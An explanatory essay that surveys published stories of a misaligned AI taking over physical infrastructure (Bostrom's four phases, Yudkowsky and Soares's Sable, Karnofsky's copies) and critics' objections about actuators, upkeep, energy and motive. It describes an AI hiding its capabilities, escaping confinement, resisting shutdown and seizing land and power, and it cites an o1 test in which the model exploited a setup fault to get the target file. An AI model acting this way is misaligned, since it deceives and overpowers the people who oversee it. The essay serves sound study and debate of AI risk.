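# Stories of a misaligned superintelligence seizing physical infrastructure, and the gaps critics find in them

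## What the stories have in common

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, AI researchers and essayists have written stories about how it could happen, mostly to make an abstract argument easier to picture. Many of the stories end with an AI controlling the physical infrastructure, meaning the power plants, grids, mines, factories, data centers and transport that machines and people both depend on. Critics have found some missing steps in these stories.

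The following story is a composite. Nobody published it in this form; it joins elements that recur from one published story to the next.

> A company operates an AI system that has become far more capable than the people who built it. One spring, construction starts on farmland outside several cities. The contractors have permits and money, but none of them can say what the buildings are for. Machines then put up more structures, without windows or doors. Engineers who study the photographs disagree about what they show. Then the power plants begin to supply these sites first. Homes get electricity for a few hours a day, and later none. A team drives to a substation to switch the supply back, but the controls no longer respond and a new wall blocks the breakers. The AI never declares war, but the structures spread across the fields and into the suburbs, leaving people less land every week.

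### The ideas behind the plot

The AI in these stories is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), requiring an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative science and sound judgment to social skills. Social skills matter to the plot because the AI often has to get people to do things for it. A chess computer doesn't meet the definition because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which he thought too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect.

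A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would reject. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not rule this out, because more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends this thesis with some caveats. It also presents the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as getting energy and staying switched on, because these help to reach almost any other aim.

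In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to talk of machine ambition or resentment because it makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. The argument assumes only a system that selects actions that improve its chances of completing a task. They add that extra resources or continued operation could become useful to such a system, depending on its design and constraints, but this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

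*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. A misaligned AI that lacks this ability cannot take over. If an obedient AI had it, the people who control the AI could use it to take over, which the paper lists as a separate risk.

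### Six steps

The composite story breaks into six steps, and a takeover of this kind needs all of them.

1. **The AI wants physical resources.** Whatever its final aim is, more land, material and energy would help.
2. **It can act on the physical world.** A program moves matter only through an actuator, such as a robot arm, a valve or a hired person.
3. **It controls infrastructure that people run.** It may have broken into the control systems, or the owners may have put it in charge.
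4. **It can keep that infrastructure running and growing without those people.**
5. **People fail to stop it.** Perhaps they do not notice in time, or they notice and lose.
6. **The end state leaves people no room.** They die, or they live on whatever the AI does not use.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to mistake for a single step. Someone who breaks into a power plant's control system can change its output the same day. But the plant will still need a crew to replace a pump that fails a month later, and the new pump has to come from a factory with its own crew. In the composite story, machines put up the structures, but the reader never learns who built the machines or who repairs them, so step 4 happens without being described.

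The last step also needs more argument than it seems to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances and some could adapt. They ask for a separate argument for each transition in such a story. Evidence that an AI could do severe damage supports the middle of the sequence but does little to support the beginning or the end.

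### From paperclips to Sable

The best-known early version is Bostrom's, which is only a few sentences long. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It then turns first all of the earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately arbitrary. The system causes harm without malice, by competently pursuing something that is harmless on a small scale.

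Bostrom also wrote that such a system would resist any attempt to change its goal, because an agent judges such a change by the goal it has now, and an AI that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them. In the same paper he used this reasoning as reassurance, since a superintelligence that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly. The paper doesn't explain how the factories get built. The closest it comes is a list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including mature molecular manufacturing. Despite the warning in the paperclip example, the paper concludes that humanity should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect people from other dangers.

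Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a possible mechanism in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He imagined an AI that orders proteins by mail and works up from them to molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The whole route, he suggested, might take about a week. He repeated it in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and stated the general claim behind it, that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it hard to reach capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". This is step 4 above, and he treats it as following from intelligence alone.

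Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came between those two texts. It arranged the whole plot into phases and brought it to a wide audience. Later writers changed the kind of AI in the story. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that superintelligence is not necessary, because AIs with human-like skills would be a civilization-level problem if there were about as many of them as there are people. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes the essay as being about what advanced AI could do if, for whatever reason, something pointed it toward bringing down civilization, so the essay leaves step 1 to other arguments.

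The two most discussed recent stories are from 2025. A small team of forecasters published *AI 2027* in April. In it, a misaligned AI gradually gains control of the economy because handing over control makes business sense. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. Its middle chapters are about an AI called Sable, which secretly escapes from its company and grows more powerful among people who do not know it is there.

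### Bostrom's four phases

The scenario in *Superintelligence* is the most orderly of these plots, and its weak point is easy to find. Bostrom asks how an AI would get power and sets aside why it would want it.

In the *pre-criticality phase*, researchers build what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first its programmers guide its development and do most of the work, but it takes over more of that work as it gets better.

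*Recursive self-improvement* begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then makes the AI better at improving itself, and Bostrom supposes that this sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of such cycles. The explosion leaves the AI with six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization.

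*Covert preparation* comes next. The AI forms a long-term plan, and Bostrom rules out any plan that people today could see would fail. It hides how capable it has become and acts docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades its keepers to give it an internet connection or finds a security hole. Once online, it can spread to more hardware and earn or steal money for computing power and data. It can act in the physical world by hijacking robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to do things for it, or paying for services.

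The *overt implementation phase* starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may open with a strike that kills all humans and destroys any automatic systems that could oppose the AI. Bostrom suggests self-replicating weapons, which could spread unnoticed around the world from a microscopic initial stock and then act everywhere at once. In the alternative, which is closer to the composite story, the AI may not target people at all if it is sure they cannot interfere. Within days or weeks it covers the whole surface of the earth with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centers with cooling towers and space rocket launchers, and people die because their habitat is gone.

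The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the premise behind the second phase, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom starts from the observation that a small improvement in the brain gave humans command over other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer may be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. His reply weakens the argument from human history, though it does not show that a superintelligence would be weak. Bostrom's own account of that history weakens the argument a little more, because he says that better brains let people pass on culture, and that knowledge and technology then accumulated over many generations. A large part of human power therefore depends on equipment, institutions and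 trained people. A new AI would start out surrounded by all of these and dependent on them.

The stories leave this dependence out of the covert phase. The AI runs on computers it has bought, rented or stolen, but technicians look after the buildings, line crews look after the grid, and the chips wear out. The AI then begins the overt phase, possibly by killing all the people who do this work. Bostrom lists ways for the AI to make things happen in the physical world, but he does not say how it would arrange years of upkeep once nobody was willing or able to do it. He says a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the preparation.

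The plot relies on molecular nanotechnology to end the AI's dependence on human industry. In the worked example that Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, the accomplice mixes some proteins, the mixture forms crude molecular machines, and those build better machines until the AI has manufacturing of its own. If this works as described, the upkeep problem disappears, because the AI no longer needs anything that people make. If it doesn't work, or takes ten years, the AI destroys itself by striking. Bostrom does mention slower routes to power, such as hijacking politics or quietly manipulating financial markets. An AI that ruled through a captured government could go on using the existing workforce, but it would then have to keep that workforce alive. Bostrom offers the details as illustration and tells readers not to fixate on them. That is fair for the mosquito-like robots he imagines as one possible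 weapon, but the upkeep problem arises in any version of the plot where the AI's machines have to run without people.

Eleven years later, the plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accounted for the problem. As Scott Alexander retells it in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), Sable could kill everyone with an engineered plague early on, but decides against it because it would not survive without people to keep the power on and maintain the data centers. It waits until it has either enough automated factories and robot workers or nanotechnology, whichever comes first. This improves on the 2014 version, although "whichever comes first" still leaves the hardest part of the engineering undescribed.

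### When nobody seizes anything

In all of Bostrom's variants, the AI at some point takes something that people would have refused to give. Other writers describe a loss of control without any such point. Alexander mentions the possibility that humanity gradually fades into the background, as kings and nobles did in the modern era. Decisions moved elsewhere and the old titles came to matter less, without every ruler having to be overthrown by force.

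Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a separate sequence. People transfer important authority to AI systems, gradually lose their meaningful say, and then lose any realistic means of getting it back, which makes the loss permanent. They call the end state permanent human disempowerment and distinguish it from both extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilization. People might survive it and even prosper. They add that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the option of replacing them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The gradual story needs an account of how all of these stop working.

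Told this way, the composite story would have companies ordering the same structures, and the owners would get the electricity by outbidding everyone else. Each contract would be legal. By the time a government wanted the power back, hospitals, banks and its own offices might depend on whatever the structures did. Step 4 would hardly arise, because people would still be running the power plants for wages. The difficulty would lie in steps 5 and 6, which would require explaining why people did not change course over so many years, and why they ended up with no room rather than with less influence than before.

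Stories of seizure and stories of voluntary handover can both unfold slowly. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that can be patient and secretive because it does not age. It prepares slowly but still seizes control in the end. *AI 2027* falls somewhere in between, since people willingly hand over the economy, but to a system that hides its misalignment from them.

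How fast the AI gains its abilities is one of the main disagreements among people who take these risks seriously. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier writes that most of the field is much less convinced than MIRI that a single AI will rapidly outgrow all of humanity. Even *AI 2027*, whose views she calls relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more capable and power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. She complains that the book barely defends the idea of a sudden jump. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of her review that his argument does not depend on one, and Collier disagrees. Alexander makes the related complaint that in the book's plot, Sable becomes dangerous through an invented computing technique that happens to turn a gradual story into an abrupt one.

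How quickly an AI becomes dangerous affects both how much time people have to respond and how much infrastructure it can run without them. An AI that becomes dangerous overnight gives people little time to react, but human crews still run nearly everything it needs. If it gains power over many years, people have time to notice, but they may also spend those years building the automated economy it lacks. Astral Codex Ten expects this, and pictures the first superintelligence taking stock of thousands of automated factories that investors have competed to build for it.

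## Why an AI would want land, buildings and electricity

An AI that already had thousands of automated factories would still need a reason to want more of them. The usual argument that it would have one rests on four premises:

1. Most aims are easier to achieve with more computation and more material.
2. Computing and building both need energy.
3. People occupy much of the useful land and use most of the electricity.
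4. An AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to leave them enough of either.

The first premise is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess robot. The robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It also tries to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. The resources that matter are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work).

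Omohundro's reason for expecting such single-minded behavior comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. An AI that can rewrite itself would look for flaws like this and remove them, until it acted like the rational agent of economic theory. This explains why the AI would waste little, but not why it would want a lot, since a perfectly consistent agent could want very little.

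Wanting resources also does not always lead to seizing them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument on Omohundro's website, lists trade as well as theft and murder as ways of getting what others have. It adds that the same motive would lead AI systems to develop solar and fusion energy.

### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom calls the extreme result infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading-group guide to his book, defines it as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure to pursue some goal, in a way that harms people. The paperclip factories are one example. Another comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an AI consuming the Earth to build computers that would search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

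Even an AI with a modest goal may want more resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly ten paperclips and has made them. It can't be completely certain that there are ten, so it can always become slightly more certain by counting again with better sensors and more computers. If it cares about nothing else, it will prefer even a tiny gain in certainty to stopping.

*Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, states that an AI will use every joule it can get if, for every plan open to it, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected payoff. An AI that only wants to keep one button pressed meets this condition, because it can always use more energy to strengthen a fortress around the button or store more energy for repairing the fortress.

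### Why the structures look strange

The Arbital entry opens with travelers who land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. They can tell that someone built the installation, because moving matter and energy efficiently would help with almost any purpose, but they can't tell what it is for. Similarly, an engineer in the composite story might recognize a power cable without knowing what the power was used for.

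Most buildings look familiar because they are designed for people. Doors, windows and stairs have no function in a structure that only machines enter. A designer far better than any human engineer might also use methods that nobody has seen before. Arbital compares this to chess, where a spectator can be confident that a much stronger player will win but can't predict the moves, since anyone who could predict them would play just as well. Writers of takeover stories can't predict how a superintelligence would design a building either, so describing a blank wall lets them avoid guessing.

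If an AI ordered from human suppliers, it would get the transformers, cooling units and steel frames they sell, so its first sites would probably look like ordinary data centers.

### The energy arithmetic

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, roughly three million times as much. If the machines' power use started at 55 gigawatts, it would match all of that sunlight after about 22 doublings.

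The table shows when it would pass this point and some earlier ones, counting from 2025.

| Power use reaches | Doublings | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world generates now (about 3.5 terawatts) | 6.0 | 2031 | 2055 |
| Enough waste heat to warm the planet as much as doubled carbon dioxide would (about 1,900 terawatts) | 15.1 | 2040 | 2100 |
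| The output of solar panels covering all land (about 6,000 terawatts) | 16.7 | 2042 | 2109 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth (about 173,000 terawatts) | 21.6 | 2047 | 2133 |

A doubling time of five years is close to the current pace, since the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. A doubling time of one year would require machines that build power plants and factories far faster than people do. The dates depend much less on the starting figure. Data centers also run banks and websites, but if AI used only half of their electricity, each date would come one doubling time later.

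People would be in serious trouble well before power use reached the level in the last row. Nearly all the electricity that machines use ends up as heat. If the electricity comes from nuclear fission or fusion, that heat is added to what the Sun already supplies. At 1,900 terawatts, the added heat would be about 3.7 watts for every square meter of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about as much, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C in the long run. Two more doublings of power use would quadruple the added heat.

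Solar panels would avoid most of this problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, but they need space. If sunlight at ground level averages 200 watts per square meter and the panels convert a fifth of it, they would cover half of all land after about 16 doublings and all of it one doubling later, leaving no land for growing food.

Better algorithms could reduce the electricity that each AI needs. On the podcast The Great Simplification in November 2025, Soares pointed out that training an AI takes as much electricity as a city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb. With better algorithms, an AI with a limited task might need very little electricity, but an AI that always benefits from more computation would use the electricity saved to do more of it.

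### What indifference would lead to

Soares defends the fourth premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which deals only with an AI that does not care about people at all. He argues that such an AI could mine asteroids and harvest the Earth too. Living things hold little energy compared with the rest of the solar system, but harvesting them is still worthwhile whenever it yields more energy than it uses. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that getting rid of them may be easier than guarding against a rival.

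The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the post that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase its eventual resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. He still thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between AI systems, because a few days' lead could decide which of them gets most of the resources, and any that slowed down to spare people could lose out. He also finds it much more plausible that the byproducts of rapid industrialization would ruin the climate than that an AI would kill people by enclosing the Sun. Soares answered that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

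### Useful things that an AI might not pursue

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this settles what an AI would do. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for takeover has to show that AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own, which would require them to care very little about the consequences for people.

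Thorstad doubts that training will produce AIs like that. Simple programs have learned badly wrong goals, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests it was meant to open. He argues that language models understand instructions and morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave. As Soares told The Great Simplification, an AI will say that it should not encourage a teenager to commit suicide, but chatbots have done so after long conversations.

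Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, treats the question mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagines an agent whose preferences over outcomes are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance. A goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power qualifies, but the result often predicts little, because nobody can say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A data center might be better for one aim and a seat in government for another. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so the stories have better grounds for giving this motive to a superintelligence than to a weaker system. But AI companies don't choose goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train away the tendency to seek power.

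An AI's aims might also be limited in size or in time. Arbital's entry acknowledges that an AI with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for side effects would take only what the task required, but says someone would probably have to design it that way on purpose. A short time horizon would also weaken the motive, because an AI that cares only about finishing a job this afternoon gains nothing from a power plant that takes three years to build.

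Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that companies will not settle for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training on harder and harder problems rewards persistence, and cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to get a secret file by breaking into a program, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy output the file.

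That episode shows persistence on a limited task, which is different from wanting electricity. Commercial pressure can also discourage heavy use of resources, since customers pay for their computing and would prefer an AI that finishes the job cheaply. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that if many superintelligences exist and most of them want little, a single one with unlimited aims is enough to cause the problem, unless the others stop it. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a helper that isn't lazy, because that could take the least effort.

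### When theft would not pay

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that has a selfish reason to leave people something. In the model, the AI does not value human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It buys the zinc as long as a government can credibly punish theft. Thompson then examines three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish.

In the first, there are rival superintelligences, and people can move part of their production to the territory of one that takes less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets a large payoff *S* once and a small payoff *s* in every later period, because production has moved away. If it skims, it gets a moderate payoff *T* every period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to a payoff one period away. A patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. Skimming is the better choice when

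*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, for example, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 0.5.

In the second case, one AI rules everyone and people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since a program with backups has no natural lifespan.

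In the third, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It does so when *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is its gain from trade, *I* is its gain from ignoring people, and *β* is the weight it gives to a later delivery. A less patient AI ignores them, and they stay at subsistence.

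The long time horizon that would make an AI want power plants also makes it patient, and in this model, the more patient an AI is, the less reason it has to plunder. But this result depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, meaning that people's future output is worth more to the AI than whatever it could do with the site after taking everything. If machines could produce more zinc there once the people had gone, *s* would be larger than *T*. Then *S* − *s* would be smaller than *S* − *T*, no *δ* below 1 could satisfy the inequality, and patience would give the AI another reason to clear the site. Thompson acknowledges that a self-sufficient AI might do people great harm as a side effect and suggests that they could pay it to hold back, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

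Yudkowsky makes a related objection to the idea that trade would protect people. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. The calculation covers only cases where the weaker country continues to exist, and it leaves out whether the stronger one would gain more by taking the land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the price of their hay.

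### Room in space

Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond the Earth than on it. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that this lowers an AI's incentive to fight over the Earth. He uses Mars as an example of how an AI could move away gradually. Early bases would use local rock, ice and carbon dioxide but import precision parts from the Earth, and later ones would make more of their own. An early conflict would cut off those imports. Waiting would also become safer for the AI, because people would find it harder to shut down as more of it moved away. Potapov thinks the move might take several decades to a century, and he doesn't claim that the AI would become benevolent or stop seeking power.

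The argument is most convincing for the early years, when the AI still depends on human industry, but many takeover stories already have it cooperate then. The argument is weaker once the AI is independent. Potapov expects the Earth to matter less to the AI by then, but the AI may still find it worth taking.

Yudkowsky's post is about this later period. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, which makes it the obvious target for an AI expanding into space. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output if it left a gap for light to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse unless he wanted what the money was for. Likewise, an AI that valued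 nothing on Earth would have no reason to spare it, however large the rest of the solar system is.

Keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, which matters a great deal if the AI cares about people even slightly. Yudkowsky estimates that 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes much more. Christiano considers whether the AI would care at all to be the crux, because even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them. He thinks AIs could easily end up with one. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

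Both sides of this exchange picture an AI that can already use the Sun. An AI still confined to the Earth would have to give up a much larger share of the energy and land it could use in order to spare people. Human bodies alone use about fourteen times as much power as all data centers did in 2025, and farms and cities take up much of the flat land near roads and power lines, where building is easiest. An AI that cared slightly about people might still clear some of that land before it had anywhere else to build.

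## How a computer program could act on the physical world

A program can only send and receive data, so to get farmland and power plants, an AI would need actuators, such as machines or hired people, to dig and build.

Controlling one kind of actuator does little for a task that needs another kind. A program that ran every thermostat in a city could make the homes cold, but it couldn't lay a brick. In the 2023 Understanding AI article *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who said that industry needs actuators of every size from an oil refinery to an electron microscope. Troynikov added that each of these tools relies on another layer of tools. To build on farmland, the AI in the composite story needs earthmovers, cranes, cable crews and their suppliers.

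### Four routes from software to matter

An AI in a takeover story can pay people, persuade or deceive them, take over networked machines, or run machines whose owners have given it control. Most stories combine several of these.

The simplest way for a program to act on the physical world is to pay people. An AI that did remote work or traded on financial markets could use the money to hire people who never learned that their employer was a program. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent computing power without showing up in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the money. Land is harder to acquire, because only a person or an organization can legally own it. In Karnofsky's account, AIs win human allies by giving them valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies buy the property in their own names. The authorities might see nothing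 unusual. But the AI would depend on people who could sell the site or report it, and a suspicious government could freeze their bank accounts.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on their book's website, that an AI could blackmail people, trick them or just ask them for help. They mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and had not been trying to recruit anyone. These examples show that text from a machine can bring people to a place or make them fond of the machine. They involve small favors, though, and the people who came for the parade could go home once they saw there wasn't one. Lee doubts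 that an AI could get people to keep a secret from their families for months, because people mostly trust old friends and those they meet in person.

An AI might not need people's loyalty to direct their work. One of Lee's readers wrote in the comments on Understanding AI that warehouse workers already pack whatever the software tells them to, and drivers follow the directions on their phones. An AI that controlled this software could redirect goods or traffic without persuading anyone, but it could give only the kinds of orders that people already take from the software. Warehouse workers would not, for example, pour the foundations of a power station because the software told them to.

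An AI could avoid relying on people by breaking into machines, but it could do only what those machines can do. A hijacked pump, for example, can only pump or stop. Robots are more versatile, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a very capable AI could do more with existing robots than their owners can, though better software would not let a welding robot bolted to a factory floor move around. Lee wrote in 2023 that there were far fewer industrial robots than human workers, and that most did one job in one factory.

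Owners may also willingly give an AI control of their machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots and be proud of their boldness. The AI would then not need to steal passwords or recruit secret helpers, and the owners would pay for repairs to the robots.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's essay combines these routes with an estimate of how many AIs with human-like skills there could be. In its example, the first such AI appears around 2036, has no body, and can do anything a person working remotely can do.

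Training an AI takes far more computation than running it afterwards, so the hardware that trained the first system could run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then keep one copy running for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

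Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Google or Intel when he wrote the essay, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If training took a year, the same hardware could run 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the hardware must be four times as fast and could run more than a billion.

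Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computation human-level AI would need, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate for that figure alone would reduce the result to 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using central estimates throughout would give an even larger number than his, but for an AI that arrives later. A reader objected that the developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that a company that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked.

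The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it, so their number might grow into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about such a population even if none of its members could ever come to Earth.

Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs work together. When a reader asked why they would, he said there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed in very similar ways might well have more in common with one another than with people. If their aims conflicted, large numbers would be much less useful.

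The copies would be vulnerable at first because most of them would run in a few places that people could attack or shut down. So Karnofsky has them acquire what he calls an AI headquarters, a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build factories. Human allies could own it on paper. The AIs would then buy more land and computing power until they had enough weapons and allies that governments hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Eventually, AIs elsewhere would join in.

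The calculation supports the first part of this plan better than the second. Three hundred million copies would be an enormous workforce for programming, trading, research and hacking. But the world's working-age population also includes people who pour concrete and repair power lines, and the copies would add no physical labor. Karnofsky assumes that the headquarters can buy or build what it needs to move from office work to heavy industry.

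### Whether money and intelligence would be enough

Lee questions that supposition. He agrees that AI may become better than people at cognitive work, but points out that an AI acting on its own would start without control of any workers, infrastructure or natural resources. He compares it to Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard couldn't build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The Manhattan Project eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and when the first bombs were ready, President Truman decided how to use them. An AI that designed a new weapon would also need people to build it, and might lose control of it to them.

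Lee also imagines a modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years, who would starve or be killed before making a gun. This comparison fits an AI less well, because an AI would start out in a world that already has the mines and workshops the time traveler lacks, along with factories, contractors and delivery services. It would still have to get them to work for it.

In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee argued that building an army of robots would be too hard even for an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. Workers would figure out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before the factories, and the deliveries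 would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but a global war would also require heavy equipment.

The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, because most of its workers did not know what they were making. But a government protected that secret, and an AI would need a similarly powerful protector. Lee's objection is much stronger for weapons than for the buildings in the composite story. Companies already build data centers and power plants, so an AI that wanted more of them could apply for permits and describe the buildings truthfully.

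Building complicated machines also takes time, even for organizations with plenty of money and talent. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Millions of AI engineers could shorten the design work and avoid many mistakes, but they would still have to wait for parts to arrive and for tests to reveal flaws in prototypes.

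Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such doubts that people who picture an AI stuck in a box don't imagine it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. They point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which shows that someone can give effective orders without being there. But such bosses usually built their organizations before they were arrested, and their power outside did not let them leave prison. The reply works against the view that a program can't affect the physical world at all, but Lee claims only that the effects would be too small or too conspicuous to add up to a takeover.

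The two sides come closest to agreeing on what would happen if owners gave AI systems control of the machines. Lee told one reader that "if we put AI in charge of everything then we're in trouble" should it turn against people. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. Karnofsky expects companies to do the opposite because it will be profitable. So they disagree partly about how much control people will give away, and no fact about AI abilities can settle that.

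### Cutting off electricity and possessing it

In the composite story, homes lose their electricity while the structures keep theirs. Cutting off a supply takes one successful action, such as opening a circuit breaker (a switch that interrupts the current), while possessing a supply means being able to use it for as long as necessary and stop other people from taking it back. Grids store little electricity, so power plants must constantly match demand. An AI that shut the plants down would also lose power for its own computers unless it had another source.

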